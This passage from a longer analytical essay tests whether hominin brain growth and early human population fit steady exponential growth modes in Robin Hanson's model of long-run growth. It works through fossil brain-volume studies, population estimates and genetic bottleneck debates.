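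Researchers have not settled whether mammals follow one curve or 30 lines. Venditti and colleagues attribute the variety of slopes to the curve, but the alternative they tested had one line per order, and several of the sharpest changes found by Smaers and colleagues occur within a single order, the primates. Researchers also disagree about whether brain size lags behind body size as lineages evolve. Venditti and colleagues see no need for a lag once the curve is included, while Neuroscience News' *Study Supports and Expands the Primate Brain Lag Hypothesis* describes a new analysis by Dunbar in which some primate lineages evolved larger bodies before larger brains.

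On balance, the mammal studies support the view that evolution pushed toward larger brains in some groups, above all primates, but not in mammals generally. The primate trend has lasted at least 55 million years, a tenth of the period covered by Hanson's brain row. There are no studies of comparable quality for roughly the first 300 million years of that period, before mammals evolved.

### Why intelligence appeared late

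Large brains and the abilities that go with them appear mostly late in animal history. Mussini looked for lineages that combine general problem-solving ability with social life, tool use and socially transmitted habits, and counted at least eight independent origins, all within roughly the last 100 million years: octopuses and their relatives, parrots, crows, elephants, whales, apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. Earlier candidates had modest brains by today's standards. *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of mammals from about 255 million years ago, had three times the relative brain size of its kin, but its EQ of 0.52 would be well below average for a living mammal. The dinosaurs with the largest brains for their body size were about level with ostriches.

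Either a sudden change of pace or a steady rise in the maximum could produce this clustering. Russell's fitted line reaches an EQ of 1, the average for living mammals, only about 70 million years ago. If tool use and complex societies require an EQ of at least 1, they are unlikely to have appeared earlier in mammals or birds, and once the most encephalized lineages had passed that threshold, others would follow. Mussini prefers this kind of explanation to an environmental trigger such as global cooling, noting that parrots probably became intelligent in the tropics, before the main cooling.

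The timing also bears on the "hard-steps" model, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. A hard step is an event that is necessary for human existence but so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth's habitable lifetime. Observers can exist only where all the hard steps happened in time, and later versions of the model, including one by Hanson, predict that in those places the steps will be spaced roughly evenly. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists five popular candidates, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*. It finds that they are on average 0.84 billion years apart and that the longest gap is no more than about three times the shortest.

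If the step from animals to humans was hard, the half billion years between them does not measure how fast brains grow. The gap would be about that long however unlikely the step was, and the growth of brains along the way would be part of the one history that happened to produce observers. Mills and colleagues propose instead that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest that each transition became likely once the global environment permitted it, and that humans appeared late because the conditions for them took that long to develop. They present this as a testable alternative, not a refutation of the older model. If they are right, the length of the brain era would still depend on something other than a steady growth rate.

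In the Overcoming Bias post on brain size, Hanson argues that the step from animals to humans was not hard, because the biggest brains grew consistently and human-level intelligence followed quickly once they were large enough. He concludes that this step cannot be a major part of the "great filter", his term for whatever makes spacefaring life so rare. The growth of the biggest brains is poor evidence for this, because anyone able to ask the question must descend from a lineage whose brains grew enough. The eight origins are better evidence, since human observers could exist without clever crows or octopuses. They support Hanson's conclusion that large brains were likely to evolve, but they do not support an estimate of a doubling time.

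### A record compared with an economy

World product is a total. It grows exponentially because people use part of what they produce to support more people and make more tools, which then produce more.

The largest brain has no such effect on its successor. The record passes between unrelated lineages, and a whale with an 8-kilogram brain does not help produce a 16-kilogram one. In the diffusion formula, the growth rate depends on the variability of brains and the multiplication of lineages, not on the size of the current record. Similarly, the height of the world's tallest building has risen along with the economy, but a constant doubling time would not make it another measure of output.

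A process closer to economic growth may have underlain the record. Mussini argues that diversity produces more diversity, because new species create new ways of life for others, and compares this with innovation in economies and technology. If so, Hanson's table should track the number of lineages, whose doubling time need not be 34 million years. Primates are another possible exception. Venditti and colleagues mention escalating feedback between brain and behaviour as one explanation for the primate trend. Such feedback would compound, but only within one order of mammals.

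Hanson includes brains on the grounds that the next mode had to wait for one species with a large enough brain, and for that purpose maximum brain size is the right thing to track. But the jump factor of about 150 from brains to hunters is the doubling time of maximum brain size divided by the doubling time of the human population, so it does not show that any one process became 150 times faster.

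## Brain growth within the human lineage

Hanson's table tracks brain size until two million years ago and human population after that. Hominin brains had hardly begun to grow by then. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, put the average endocranial volume (the volume of the braincase) at 461 millilitres for *Australopithecus africanus*, which lived until a little over two million years ago, and at 1,330 for people today. The brain therefore roughly tripled during the hunting mode. Over two million years, that is one doubling about every 1.3 million years, compared with 34 million years for brain size in Hanson's animal row and 224,000 years for population in his hunting row.

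The starting brain size is uncertain, but this has little effect on the doubling time. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* gives a range of 391 to 568 ml for adults of *A. africanus*. Starting from the low end gives a doubling time of 1.1 million years, and starting from the high end gives 1.6 million. Larger bodies don't explain the growth. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, compared hominin species with chimpanzees and concluded that hominin brains, like those of some other primates, kept growing beyond what body size predicts.

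### A doubling time of 1.7 million years

The fullest series of measurements comes from Gingerich (2022), *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, which combined fourteen earlier studies into one list of 233 skulls spanning 3.19 million years. Where the studies disagreed about a skull's volume or age, Gingerich took the median. He left out the heavy-jawed australopiths, which were a side branch, and two late species with small brains, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, so the list follows only the broad lineage that led to modern humans. A lineage chosen because it ends in large brains is bound to show an increase, as Lineweaver argued with the example of elephants' noses, so the useful information is how fast and how steadily brain size increased.

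Gingerich plotted the natural logarithm of volume against time, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. The best line through all the skulls rises by 0.416 per million years. Its doubling time is

ln 2 / 0.416 = 0.693 / 0.416 ≈ 1.67 million years

At this rate, brains doubled 1.9 times over the whole series. However, the line starts too low because brains grew very little in the first million years. It gives a volume of 375 ml at 3.19 million years ago, when *Australopithecus afarensis* averaged 446 ml by Tattersall and colleagues' figures.

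To look for such pauses, Gingerich grouped the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, about the usual error in their dates, and smoothed the bin averages slightly. He then measured the rate of change between pairs of bins. If brains grow steadily, the rate is the same over short and long intervals. If they change at random, increases and decreases partly cancel, so the rate over an interval four times as long is half as high. If they fluctuate around a fixed size, the rate over that longer interval is a quarter as high.

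This test divided the series into four phases. Brain size was roughly static from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago and increased until 1.5 million years ago. It was static again until 0.7 million years ago, then increased until about 10,000 years ago. The two growth phases total 1.2 million years. If they account for the whole threefold increase, brain size doubled about every 750,000 years during those phases.

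How the phases are classified depends partly on the width of the time bins. With bins of 50,000 years, the two growth phases can't be distinguished from random change. With bins of 200,000 years, they look directional again, but the static phases look random. Gingerich found turning points near 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago in most versions, although the boundaries are blurred. He found no simple match between the turning points and changes in climate, other animals or hominin behaviour. The dates of the changes are better supported than any claim about the kind of change between them. The figure of 1.67 million years, like Hanson's 34 million years for animals, averages over very uneven growth.

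### Breaks in the trend

DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, used a different method on 985 skulls of apes and hominins from the last ten million years. They fitted a chain of straight segments and estimated from the data where each segment should end. The breaks came 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago. They describe both in the abstract as "positive rate changes", but in their results growth sped up at the first break and slowed down at the second.

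The slopes are in base-10 logarithms, so the doubling time is 0.301 divided by the slope. The table compares the results with Gingerich's and with those of a second analysis of the same data, Villmoare and Grabowski's *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction* (2022).

| Source | Period (years ago) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Gingerich, all skulls | 3.2 million to 10,000 | 1.7 million years |
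| DeSilva and colleagues | before 2.1 million | 10 million years |
| DeSilva and colleagues | 2.1 to 1.5 million | 0.9 million years |
| DeSilva and colleagues | 1.5 million to 3,000 | 1.6 million years |
| Villmoare and Grabowski | 2.1 to 1.3 million | 0.9 million years |
| Villmoare and Grabowski | since 1.3 million | 2.2 million years |

Researchers agree that brain growth accelerated sharply close to two million years ago. Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, also places a break at 2.1 million years ago, based on 193 fossils. Researchers agree much less on what followed. Weber finds only one other break, 113,000 years ago, and DeSilva and colleagues find steady growth during the 800,000 years in which Gingerich finds none. A single segment from 1.5 million years ago almost to the present would average out a pause and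 a later burst. The disputed period also has few skulls. Of the 985 in DeSilva and colleagues' data, only 97 belong to *Homo* from the Early and Middle Pleistocene, which ended about 130,000 years ago, whereas 699 are from the last 12,000 years.

### Growth within species and between them

Average hominin brain size can rise because brains get larger within each species or because larger-brained species replace smaller-brained ones. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues separated these two effects using 285 skulls in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024). Many species assignments, dates and body masses are uncertain, so they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with its own plausible family tree. They found that brain size increased over time within species. Across species, brain size followed body mass, and time had no significant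 additional effect.

Brain size also increased faster within later species, and fastest within Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues therefore describe a gradual increase that accelerated. If they are right, hominin brains had no single doubling time, and their growth resembled the hyperbolic growth in Roodman's model. The correction for body size is limited because 184 of the skulls had no body mass estimate, so the team drew values from the known range for each species. Filling the gaps a different way gave the same results.

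Tattersall and colleagues conclude that most increases in brain size arrived with new species, rather than within existing ones. In Africa, they see no consistent increase between about two million and 900,000 years ago. Two skulls from about 1.6 million years ago have brain volumes of 848 and 804 ml, one from 1.2 to 1.4 million years ago has 1,067 ml, and one from about 900,000 years ago has only 700 to 800 ml. *Homo heidelbergensis* then appears by about 600,000 years ago with an average of 1,227 ml. They see a possible exception in Java, where average volumes rose from 917 to 986 to 1,148 ml, but suspect that the youngest of these skulls belong to another species.

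Part of this disagreement is about where one species ends and the next begins. A braincase from Ceprano in Italy, about 400,000 years old, is hard to classify. According to *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage*, it has an enlarged volume of 1,165 ml but still has the long, low shape of *Homo erectus*. If researchers recognize more species, more of the growth falls between them. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, cite an estimate by Andrew Du and colleagues that 64% to 88% of the trend arose within lineages, depending on the classification. The estimate supports Püschel and colleagues' view that most of the growth happened within lineages, but does not show that the growth was smooth.

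In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) question whether brain growth had a consistent direction. They measured 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls and compared six models of how the braincase changed. For the main change in shape, which tracks the expansion of the braincase, a random walk with no preferred direction received over 90% of the support in both the modern human and Neanderthal lineages, while gradual directional selection received less than 4%. For the overall size of the braincase, the best model in both lineages was stasis.

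Stasis is a surprising result for a braincase that grew this much. The method compares group averages, and with only six groups in one lineage and five in the other, simple models have an advantage. The Neanderthal results are also sensitive to the choice of groups. When Hubbe and Harvati removed the earliest *Homo* or merged the two Neanderthal groups, the best-supported models were sudden change or movement toward an optimum.

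Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, asked instead whether chance could have produced so much growth. When individuals' reproductive success has nothing to do with their brain size, the average still drifts, and it drifts further in small populations. Roseman and Auerbach calculated the variance of the logarithm of brain size after t generations as

e × t / N

Here e measures the heritable variation in brain size (0.009) and N is the effective population size (5,000), roughly the number of individuals who breed. Over 74,000 generations, or a little over two million years, the standard deviation is 0.36, so drift alone would typically change brain size by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. The observed increase is 3.4 standard deviations from zero, which makes drift a poor explanation. In a second model, where mutation keeps supplying new variation, the increase is 2.1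 standard deviations from zero.

Roseman and Auerbach conclude that natural selection was involved in brain growth, but that the pace was within the normal range for evolution. The selection needed to sustain this growth over the long run is so weak that field biologists would probably not detect it in a living population. Roseman and Auerbach think brain size probably followed an optimum that kept shifting. This is compatible with Hubbe and Harvati's result, because a shifting optimum can produce a fossil series that looks like a random walk.

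The difference matters for the growth series because, if brain size followed a random walk, Gingerich's slope of 0.416 correctly describes what happened but doesn't reflect an underlying growth rate that would have continued. Ben-Dor and Barkai believe there was a persistent push toward larger brains, weak enough to look like noise over short periods but visible as a trend over long ones. They also report that this would be unusual, since in a survey of 251 fossil trait series, directional change was the best model in only 5% of cases, or 13% with more sensitive methods.

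### The recent decrease

DeSilva and colleagues found a third break, about 3,000 years ago, after which brains shrank. Their slope implies a loss of 11%. Tattersall and colleagues get nearly the same amount by comparing *Homo sapiens* from the Upper Palaeolithic (1,499 ml) with people today (1,330 ml). They report the loss as 12.7% because they divide the difference by the modern figure.

Villmoare and Grabowski dispute that there was any decrease. More than half of DeSilva and colleagues' skulls come from the last 100 years of a series almost ten million years long, and only 23 date from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the change supposedly happened. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the skulls by century and limited the analysis to modern humans, the break disappeared. They also found no significant break near 3,000 years ago in the full data. They conclude that human brain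 size has been stable for 300,000 years.

DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that averaging by century can give one unusual skull as much weight as hundreds of others. They replaced a disputed museum collection, added skulls from the thinly sampled period and compared averages directly. *H. sapiens* averaged 1,458 ml in the Pleistocene, based on 136 skulls, and 1,304 ml recently. Two larger sets of modern measurements also gave significantly lower values than the Pleistocene skulls. The reply lists studies going back to 1934 that reported a decrease. Many of them found it within a single region, so a different mix of populations in the modern sample is unlikely to explain the whole decrease.

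The decrease in brain size is probably real, but its date is not settled. Comparing two averages shows that brains became smaller, but not when, and the evidence for 3,000 years ago still depends on few skulls. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a model of brain evolution that also produces a recent decrease, but a much smaller one of about 20 grams, starting some 180,000 years ago.

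For the growth series, a loss of 11% is only about a sixth of a doubling. The cause of the loss matters more because it bears on whether larger brains drove later growth. Both sides also agree that *H. sapiens* brains did not grow during the Pleistocene. On their evidence, brain growth in our lineage had stopped by about 300,000 years ago, long before farming. This conflicts with Püschel and colleagues, who found an increase within *H. sapiens*, and with Gingerich's last phase if that phase continued in our species.

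### A separate mode or a transition

Gingerich's doubling time of 1.67 million years is about 20 times shorter than the animal figure and about 7 times longer than the hunting figure. Giving hominin brains their own row in Hanson's table would split the roughly 150-fold jump from animals to hunters into two smaller jumps, and would affect any forecast based on the size of the jumps. Hanson has no formal test for a mode, but his other rows suggest that he looks for steady exponential growth, several doublings, a large jump at each end, and one mode taking over from another.

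Hanson included brains because of the wait for a land animal with hands and a large enough brain, and that is the best argument for a separate row for the human lineage. Its growth from 461 to 1,330 ml fits that description better than any brain growth in fish or whales. The acceleration two million years ago is also clearer than any other change in the brain record, and the growth that followed lasted far longer than farming and industry combined.

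The slow first term in Hanson's March 2000 draft resembles such a row. Its doubling time of 1.37 million years and its end in 691,000 B.C. are both close to Gingerich's figures, in which the last growth phase begins 700,000 years ago. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since the term described population, not brains.

The main problem is that hominin brains doubled fewer than two times, whereas Hanson's other modes had between seven and sixteen doublings. Over so few doublings, exponential growth is hard to tell from linear growth. Exponential growth from 461 to 1,330 ml over the last two million years would give 783 ml at the halfway point, and linear growth would give 896 ml, a difference of 14%. The standard deviation of brain volume among living people is about 10%, and fossils from around the halfway point are scarce. Two African skulls of about that age, both 995 ml, are closer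 to the linear figure.

The small jumps of 20 and 7 are a weaker objection. They fall outside the range of 145 to 250 in Hanson's preferred model, but excluding modes because their jumps are small would leave only large jumps in the series, so its regularity would no longer be evidence of a pattern.

Hanson has already treated one intermediate rate, the 58-year doubling time in his sum of exponentials, as a transition. That rate is about 16 times faster than farming. The rate of hominin brain growth similarly falls between two very different rates. Its length of two million years is also reasonable for a transition. This is 6% of a 34-million-year doubling time, compared with about 1% for the transition from hunting to farming and nearly 50% for the transition from farming to industry.

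But hominin brain growth didn't fit Hanson's formula for a transition. In the formula, growth speeds up until it reaches the rate of the new mode. The acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found would fit this, but the slowdown in DeSilva and colleagues' data does not, and brain growth never came close to the hunting rate. At that rate, doubling every 224,000 years, a brain that started at 461 ml would now be about 220 litres. The formula also adds two contributions to the same total, but brain volume and population don't contribute to any common total.

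Brain growth in the human lineage is still better described as a transition, because it began at almost the same time as the hunting mode, not before it, and, if it ended 300,000 years ago, continued through about 85% of that mode. By the same reasoning, the animal row should end two million years ago, so that the two rows don't overlap. For the land animal with hands, if growth starts from a Cambrian brain of a tenth of a gram, this change lengthens the doubling time from 40 to 45 million years and raises the jump to hunting from a factor of about 180 to about 200.

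This conclusion depends on the hunting row being right. If the hominin population was not yet doubling every 224,000 years two million years ago, brain growth came before the hunting mode, and the case for a separate row is stronger. Ben‐Dor and Barkai report that the maximum distance over which people carried stone rose about a hundredfold over roughly the same period, which hints that something besides brains was growing. That rise would mean a doubling about every 300,000 years. They warn that their figures come from separate studies in different regions and are only maximum distances, so the figures can't show whether the growth was steady.

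## Early human population as a growth mode

The doubling time of Hanson's hunting mode comes from three population estimates: 10,000 people in 2 million B.C., half a million in 750,000 B.C. and 4 million in 10,000 B.C. Population can stand in for world product here because output per head hardly changed before farming. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) puts output per head at $92 a year in 1 million B.C. and $93 in 10,000 B.C., in 1990 prices. De Long inferred these incomes from population growth, so any error in the early population figures also causes an error in early world product.

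### Doubling times from three points

Growth from 10,000 to 4 million is a factor of 400, or 8.64 doublings. Over 1.99 million years, this gives

1,990,000 / 8.64 ≈ 230,000 years

In the first segment, the population grows 50-fold in 1.25 million years and doubles every 221,000 years. In the second, it grows eightfold in 740,000 years and doubles every 247,000 years. The rates differ by little more than 10%, so growth looks steady across the two segments.

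An exponential curve has two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate, so fitting it to two of the three points leaves only one to test the fit. A curve through the first and last points gives 431,000 people in 750,000 B.C., close to the half a million in the data. But the half a million is an estimate for the whole period from 1 million to 500,000 B.C., and Hanson entered it at the midpoint. The curve rises from about 200,000 to about 900,000 people over that period, so the close match depends on the choice of date.

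The table shows how the doubling times change under other reasonable choices. The last two rows use alternative population estimates for the middle and the start of the series.

| Choice | Before the middle point | After the middle point | Whole span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's three points | 221,000 years | 247,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Half a million placed at 1 million B.C. | 177,000 years | 330,000 years | 230,000 years |
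| Half a million placed at 500,000 B.C. | 266,000 years | 163,000 years | 230,000 years |
| 125,000 people in 750,000 B.C. | 343,000 years | 148,000 years | 230,000 years |
| 100,000 people in 2 million B.C. | 538,000 years | 247,000 years | 374,000 years |

Depending on the choice, growth slows by almost half, more than doubles, or stays the same. The average over the whole span is less sensitive, since even a tenfold change in the starting population changes it by a factor of only 1.6. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson derived a doubling time of about a quarter of a million years on the condition that growth was "fairly steady". The three points give an average rate, but they can't establish that growth was steady.

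### Where the estimates come from

The figure of 4 million comes from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). The economist Michael Kremer used the figure in a 1993 population series, De Long used Kremer's series, and Hanson used De Long's. Angus Maddison, who compiled the other standard series of long-run output, also relied heavily on the atlas for dates before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a supplement to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

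Agreement among such series is therefore weak evidence that they are right. De Long found most long-run estimates close together but warned that this "does not mean that the estimates are correct". He noted one exception, an estimate for about 5000 B.C. that was eight times higher than the others. That is almost the date when Hanson's farming mode takes over. The Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research group, points out in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that there are no demographic data for more than 99% of the human past.

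The estimate of half a million comes from the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss, who multiplied a population density typical of recent hunter-gatherers by the area that people occupied, judging by archaeological sites. A later calculation with a lower density gave as few as 125,000 people for the same period, the figure in the fourth row of the table. Weiss also assumed that density stayed constant, so all the growth in his estimates comes from people spreading into new territory rather than from better use of the land they already had.

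Weiss (1984), *On the Number of Members of the Genus Homo*, fits badly with a starting population of 10,000. It estimates that about 44 billion individuals lived between 4.5 million years ago and the appearance of *Homo erectus*, or some 15,000 to 18,000 births a year. If the average life lasted 20 to 25 years, between 300,000 and 450,000 individuals were alive at any one time. On these figures, the population was already close to half a million before the hunting mode began. The 5.6 doublings in Hanson's first segment are then mostly a recovery from a collapse, or the growth of one small new species next to a much larger old one.

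The 2000 paper by Hawks and colleagues, Hanson's source for the 10,000, argued for a small new species. They proposed that a small group had become isolated from an australopith population about two million years ago and had evolved quickly into the first members of our own lineage. Hanson wrote that a wide range of genetic evidence suggested to them a population of about 10,000 at that time. But the 10,000 was an assumption. BioNumbers' *Human Population Size at onset of Neolithic 10000 years before present*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, quotes the relevant passage. The team fixed its growth equation by choosing 10,000 people two million years ago and 6 million at the start of the Neolithic, the second figure taken from Weiss. The equation was ordinary compound growth:

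N(t) = N(0) × (1 + i)^t

With those endpoints, the growth rate i is about 0.0003% a year, so a population of 10,000 gains about three people in a century.

Hawks and colleagues wrote that they could not directly estimate the population just after the split with any certainty, and thought it might have stayed small for half a million years or more, until people spread widely beyond Africa. In that case, growth to half a million by 750,000 B.C. would have required a doubling every 133,000 years, and growth would then have slowed by nearly half. Other estimates of the starting population are much higher. INED, the French national institute for demographic studies, gives about 100,000 as the likely size of the first human population, spread over some four million square kilometres of East African savanna. It dates that population to about three million years ago, so average growth would have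 been even slower than in the last row of the table.

### Deevey's older estimates

Hanson's two early points replaced three estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Kremer and De Long both used Deevey's estimates, which De Long lists as 125,000 people in 1 million B.C., 1 million in 300,000 B.C. and 3.34 million in 25,000 B.C., followed by the atlas's 4 million in 10,000 B.C. Over the whole span, the population doubles every 198,000 years on average, close to Hanson's figure. But the doubling time falls from 233,000 years in the first interval to 158,000 in the second and 58,000 in the third.

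These numbers show accelerating growth. Kremer found that until 1950 the growth rate of human population was roughly proportional to its level, which makes growth hyperbolic. The last segment is the least reliable because it joins two sources. If Deevey's figure for 25,000 B.C. were too low by a sixth, that segment would show no growth.

Deevey's series implies about 260,000 people in 750,000 B.C., half of Weiss's figure. Nobody can estimate populations that old to within a factor of two, yet this difference is enough to turn an accelerating series into a steady one. Replacing Deevey's estimates with Weiss's also left Hanson with no estimates between 750,000 and 10,000 B.C., so his data could not show an acceleration late in the hunting era even if one occurred.

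### What the genetic data could reject

Hanson supports steady growth by quoting Hawks and colleagues, who write that we "cannot reject exponential growth" from two million years ago to the end of the hunting era. The University of Michigan's *Study puts 'Eve theory' of human evolution to rest* also reports that the genetic data "do not disprove" a simple exponential model. Failing to reject a model supports it only if the test would probably have rejected the model if it were false.

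Hawks and colleagues tested the model against effective population size, which is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population whose gene frequencies would drift by chance as fast as the real population's did. When a population's size varies, its long-term effective size follows the harmonic mean, which small values dominate. If a population numbers 100,000 for nine generations and 1,000 for one, the ordinary average is about 90,000 and the harmonic mean is about 9,200.

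Other factors reduce effective size below the head count. Children and old people don't breed, and some adults leave many more descendants than others. Local groups die out, and a few migrants refill their territory. Natural selection for one gene removes variation in nearby genes on the chromosome. According to Hawks and colleagues, no large mammal species has an effective size above 100,000, however many animals it contains. Researchers often multiply effective size by three to get a head count. Scientific American, for example, describes a genetic study that put the effective size 1.2 million years ago at 18,500 and the number of people at 55,500. Multiplying by three may correct for the share of people who breed, but not for crashes, local extinctions or selection.

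To test whether the population grew exponentially, the team calculated the harmonic mean of an exponential curve from 10,000 to 6 million, which is about 64,000. A third of that, about 21,000, is close to the effective size of 17,500 that an earlier study had estimated from Alu insertions, short pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome. The team therefore could not reject the curve.

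Many other histories pass the same test, so it cannot distinguish steady growth from growth that stopped halfway or from no growth at all. Half of the weight in the harmonic mean comes from the first doubling, when the population was smallest, and only about 4% comes from the last million years. If the population had followed the curve for a million years and then stayed at about 250,000 until farming began, the predicted effective size would be about 19,600, which is closer to the Alu estimate than the prediction from the full exponential curve. A constant population of 52,500 over the whole two million years would match the estimate exactly.

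A contributor to the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* makes the same point about long-run data in general, arguing that if a model is a curve plus an error term with no assumptions about the error, every curve fits, including one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. Hawks and colleagues kept their claims within what their test allowed. They called the exponential model too simple to describe population history accurately, and concluded that effective size cannot serve as an estimate of actual past numbers.

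Some of their evidence concerned growth more directly. A population that has expanded carries an excess of rare genetic variants, which makes a statistic called Tajima's D negative. For three well-studied nuclear genes it was positive, between 0.9 and 1.2. Simulations by Hawks indicated that such values are strong evidence against a tenfold expansion at any time between 150,000 and 10,000 years ago. But at the hunting rate, the population would have grown by only about 60% in 150,000 years, so these genes were not a test of steady growth either. The team suspected that selection had acted on the genes, in which case they are not evidence about population size.

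The team said that neutral genetic variation clearly older than two million years would disprove the small founding group, but they knew of none. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* later estimated that 19% of locations in the genome have a common ancestor older than that. If the effective population size had been constant at 10,000, only about 2% should be that old, and if it had been constant at 100,000, nearly all should be. The best fit was a drop from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago. Hanson's curve rises more than twentyfold between two million years ago and that date. The date and sizes are rough, because the model allows only a single sudden change and selection can preserve some old variants. The result still counts against a founding group small enough to have erased most earlier variation.

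Some genetic reconstructions show a bottleneck close to two million years ago. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* reports a steep change in population size 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago, or 1.5 to 2 million years ago assuming 25-year generations. The study describes the change as a likely artefact, because estimates of variant ages become less accurate that far back.

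Hawks has since revisited the 2000 paper in *What do we know about the ancestry of Homo erectus*. He writes that whole genomes have made it even clearer that more recent events largely mask the population dynamics of two million years ago. Skulls from Dmanisi in Georgia show that some early *H. erectus* had brains no larger than those of *Homo habilis*, and the species no longer looks like a sudden departure from its relatives. Hawks still thinks that chance changes in small populations mattered, but he now pictures several closely related groups that met and interbred, and a single founding population of 10,000 does not clearly fit that account.

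### A severe bottleneck 900,000 years ago

Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, proposed a much more dramatic break in the hunting era. They analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and inferred that human ancestors had shrunk to about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Assuming three people for every breeder, that is about 3,800 people, compared with around 250,000 on Hanson's curve. If those 3,800 were the whole population, it would have had to double about every 80,000 years afterwards to reach 4 million by 10,000 B.C.

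Genetic estimates cover only the ancestors of people alive today, so they may leave out part of the population living at the time. The team suggested that hominins then living in Europe and Asia may have left no descendants among modern humans. Hanson's series, by contrast, is meant to cover every hominin who hunted and gathered.

The team's method, FitCoal, starts from the site frequency spectrum, a tally of how many genetic variants appear in just one of the sampled genome copies, how many in two, and so on. Population history affects the tally because variants that arose long ago have had more time to spread or disappear. FitCoal looks for the history whose expected tally best matches the observed one.

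Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, objected that the bottleneck had appeared only in African populations. Non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so both groups had the same ancestors 900,000 years ago and should show the same bottleneck. They also objected that the tally discards most of the information in a genome, so very different histories can produce nearly identical tallies.

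Deng and colleagues tested this by using another program, mushi, to find a history with only a mild decline and no sudden changes, whose tally closely resembled the one expected from the bottleneck. They simulated 216 genome copies under this history, each 100 million DNA letters long, and analysed the results with three methods. Two of them, Relate and MSMC2, roughly recovered the true history. FitCoal reported a sharp, severe bottleneck that the simulated history did not contain, even when they gave it the exact expected tally with no simulation noise.

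In a second critique, *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, Cousins and Durvasula (2025) report that the bottleneck model fit the data worse than a model without a bottleneck.

Members of the original team replied in July 2026 with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence*, which checked both programs against ten billion simulations. FitCoal's expected tallies matched the simulations in 194 of 215 categories and were off by at most one generation in the others, while mushi's errors were about a hundred times larger. FitCoal also recovered a bottleneck from simulated data that contained one, and mushi did not. The researchers now find no significant difference between the bottlenecks inferred for Africans and non-Africans.

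The reply answers the first objection and casts some doubt on the mushi history that Deng and colleagues used. But the main complaint was about false bottlenecks, and recovering a real bottleneck does not show that a method avoids false ones. Relate and MSMC2 also worked from simulated genomes, not from mushi's tallies. These points and the poorer fit that Cousins and Durvasula found make a crash as deep and long as the one proposed unlikely, though a milder decline remains possible.

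Fossil and climate evidence doesn't settle the matter. The team points to a gap in the African fossil record, but in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer is surprised that a severe global climate shock left no wider gap elsewhere. *Hominin population bottleneck coincided with migration from Africa* compares the genetic proposal with a separate one based on the ages of sites in Eurasia. Climate change is the proposed cause in both, but the second bottleneck is dated to about 1.1 million years ago, some 200,000 years before the first.

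Most of these reconstructions also assume that ancestors formed a single population with random mating. If they lived in groups that seldom mixed, gene copies from different groups would have a more distant common ancestor, just as in a larger population. With a method that ignores the groups, a change in how much they mixed will then appear as a rise and fall in population size. *Dating genomic variants* suggests that population structure within Africa may explain an apparent change 5,000 to 8,000 generations ago (roughly 125,000 to 200,000 years). Cousins and Durvasula's comparison does not remove the problem, because both of their models assume random mating.

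### The forager population paradox

At the birth and death rates recorded among recent hunter-gatherers, a small population would grow to billions in less than 2,000 years. Actual prehistoric growth was much slower, a contrast anthropologists call the forager population paradox. A population must double about every 120 years to grow from 10,000 to a billion in 2,000 years. Hanson estimates that the hunter population took 224,000 years to double, nearly 1,900 times as long.

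Some researchers conclude that early populations must have grown quickly and crashed often. A population that doubled every 120 years would have to lose half its members every 120 years, or 90% every 400 years, to stay level in the long run. Over the hunting era, such a population would have gone through more than 16,000 doublings, and crashes would have cancelled all but nine of them. Its long-run growth would depend on a tiny imbalance between growth and crashes, and nothing in that account would keep the imbalance constant for two million years.

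Another explanation is a limit on food. A population can grow fast while it is small and level off when it fills its territory, as other animal populations do. The recent hunter-gatherers whose numbers grew rapidly may have been recovering from earlier losses or living in conditions that were unusual in prehistory. Food limits and population crashes probably both played a part, and their relative importance affects how to interpret the growth series. If food set the limit most of the time, long-run population growth reflects a rise in that limit, but if crashes were frequent, it mainly reflects how often disasters struck.

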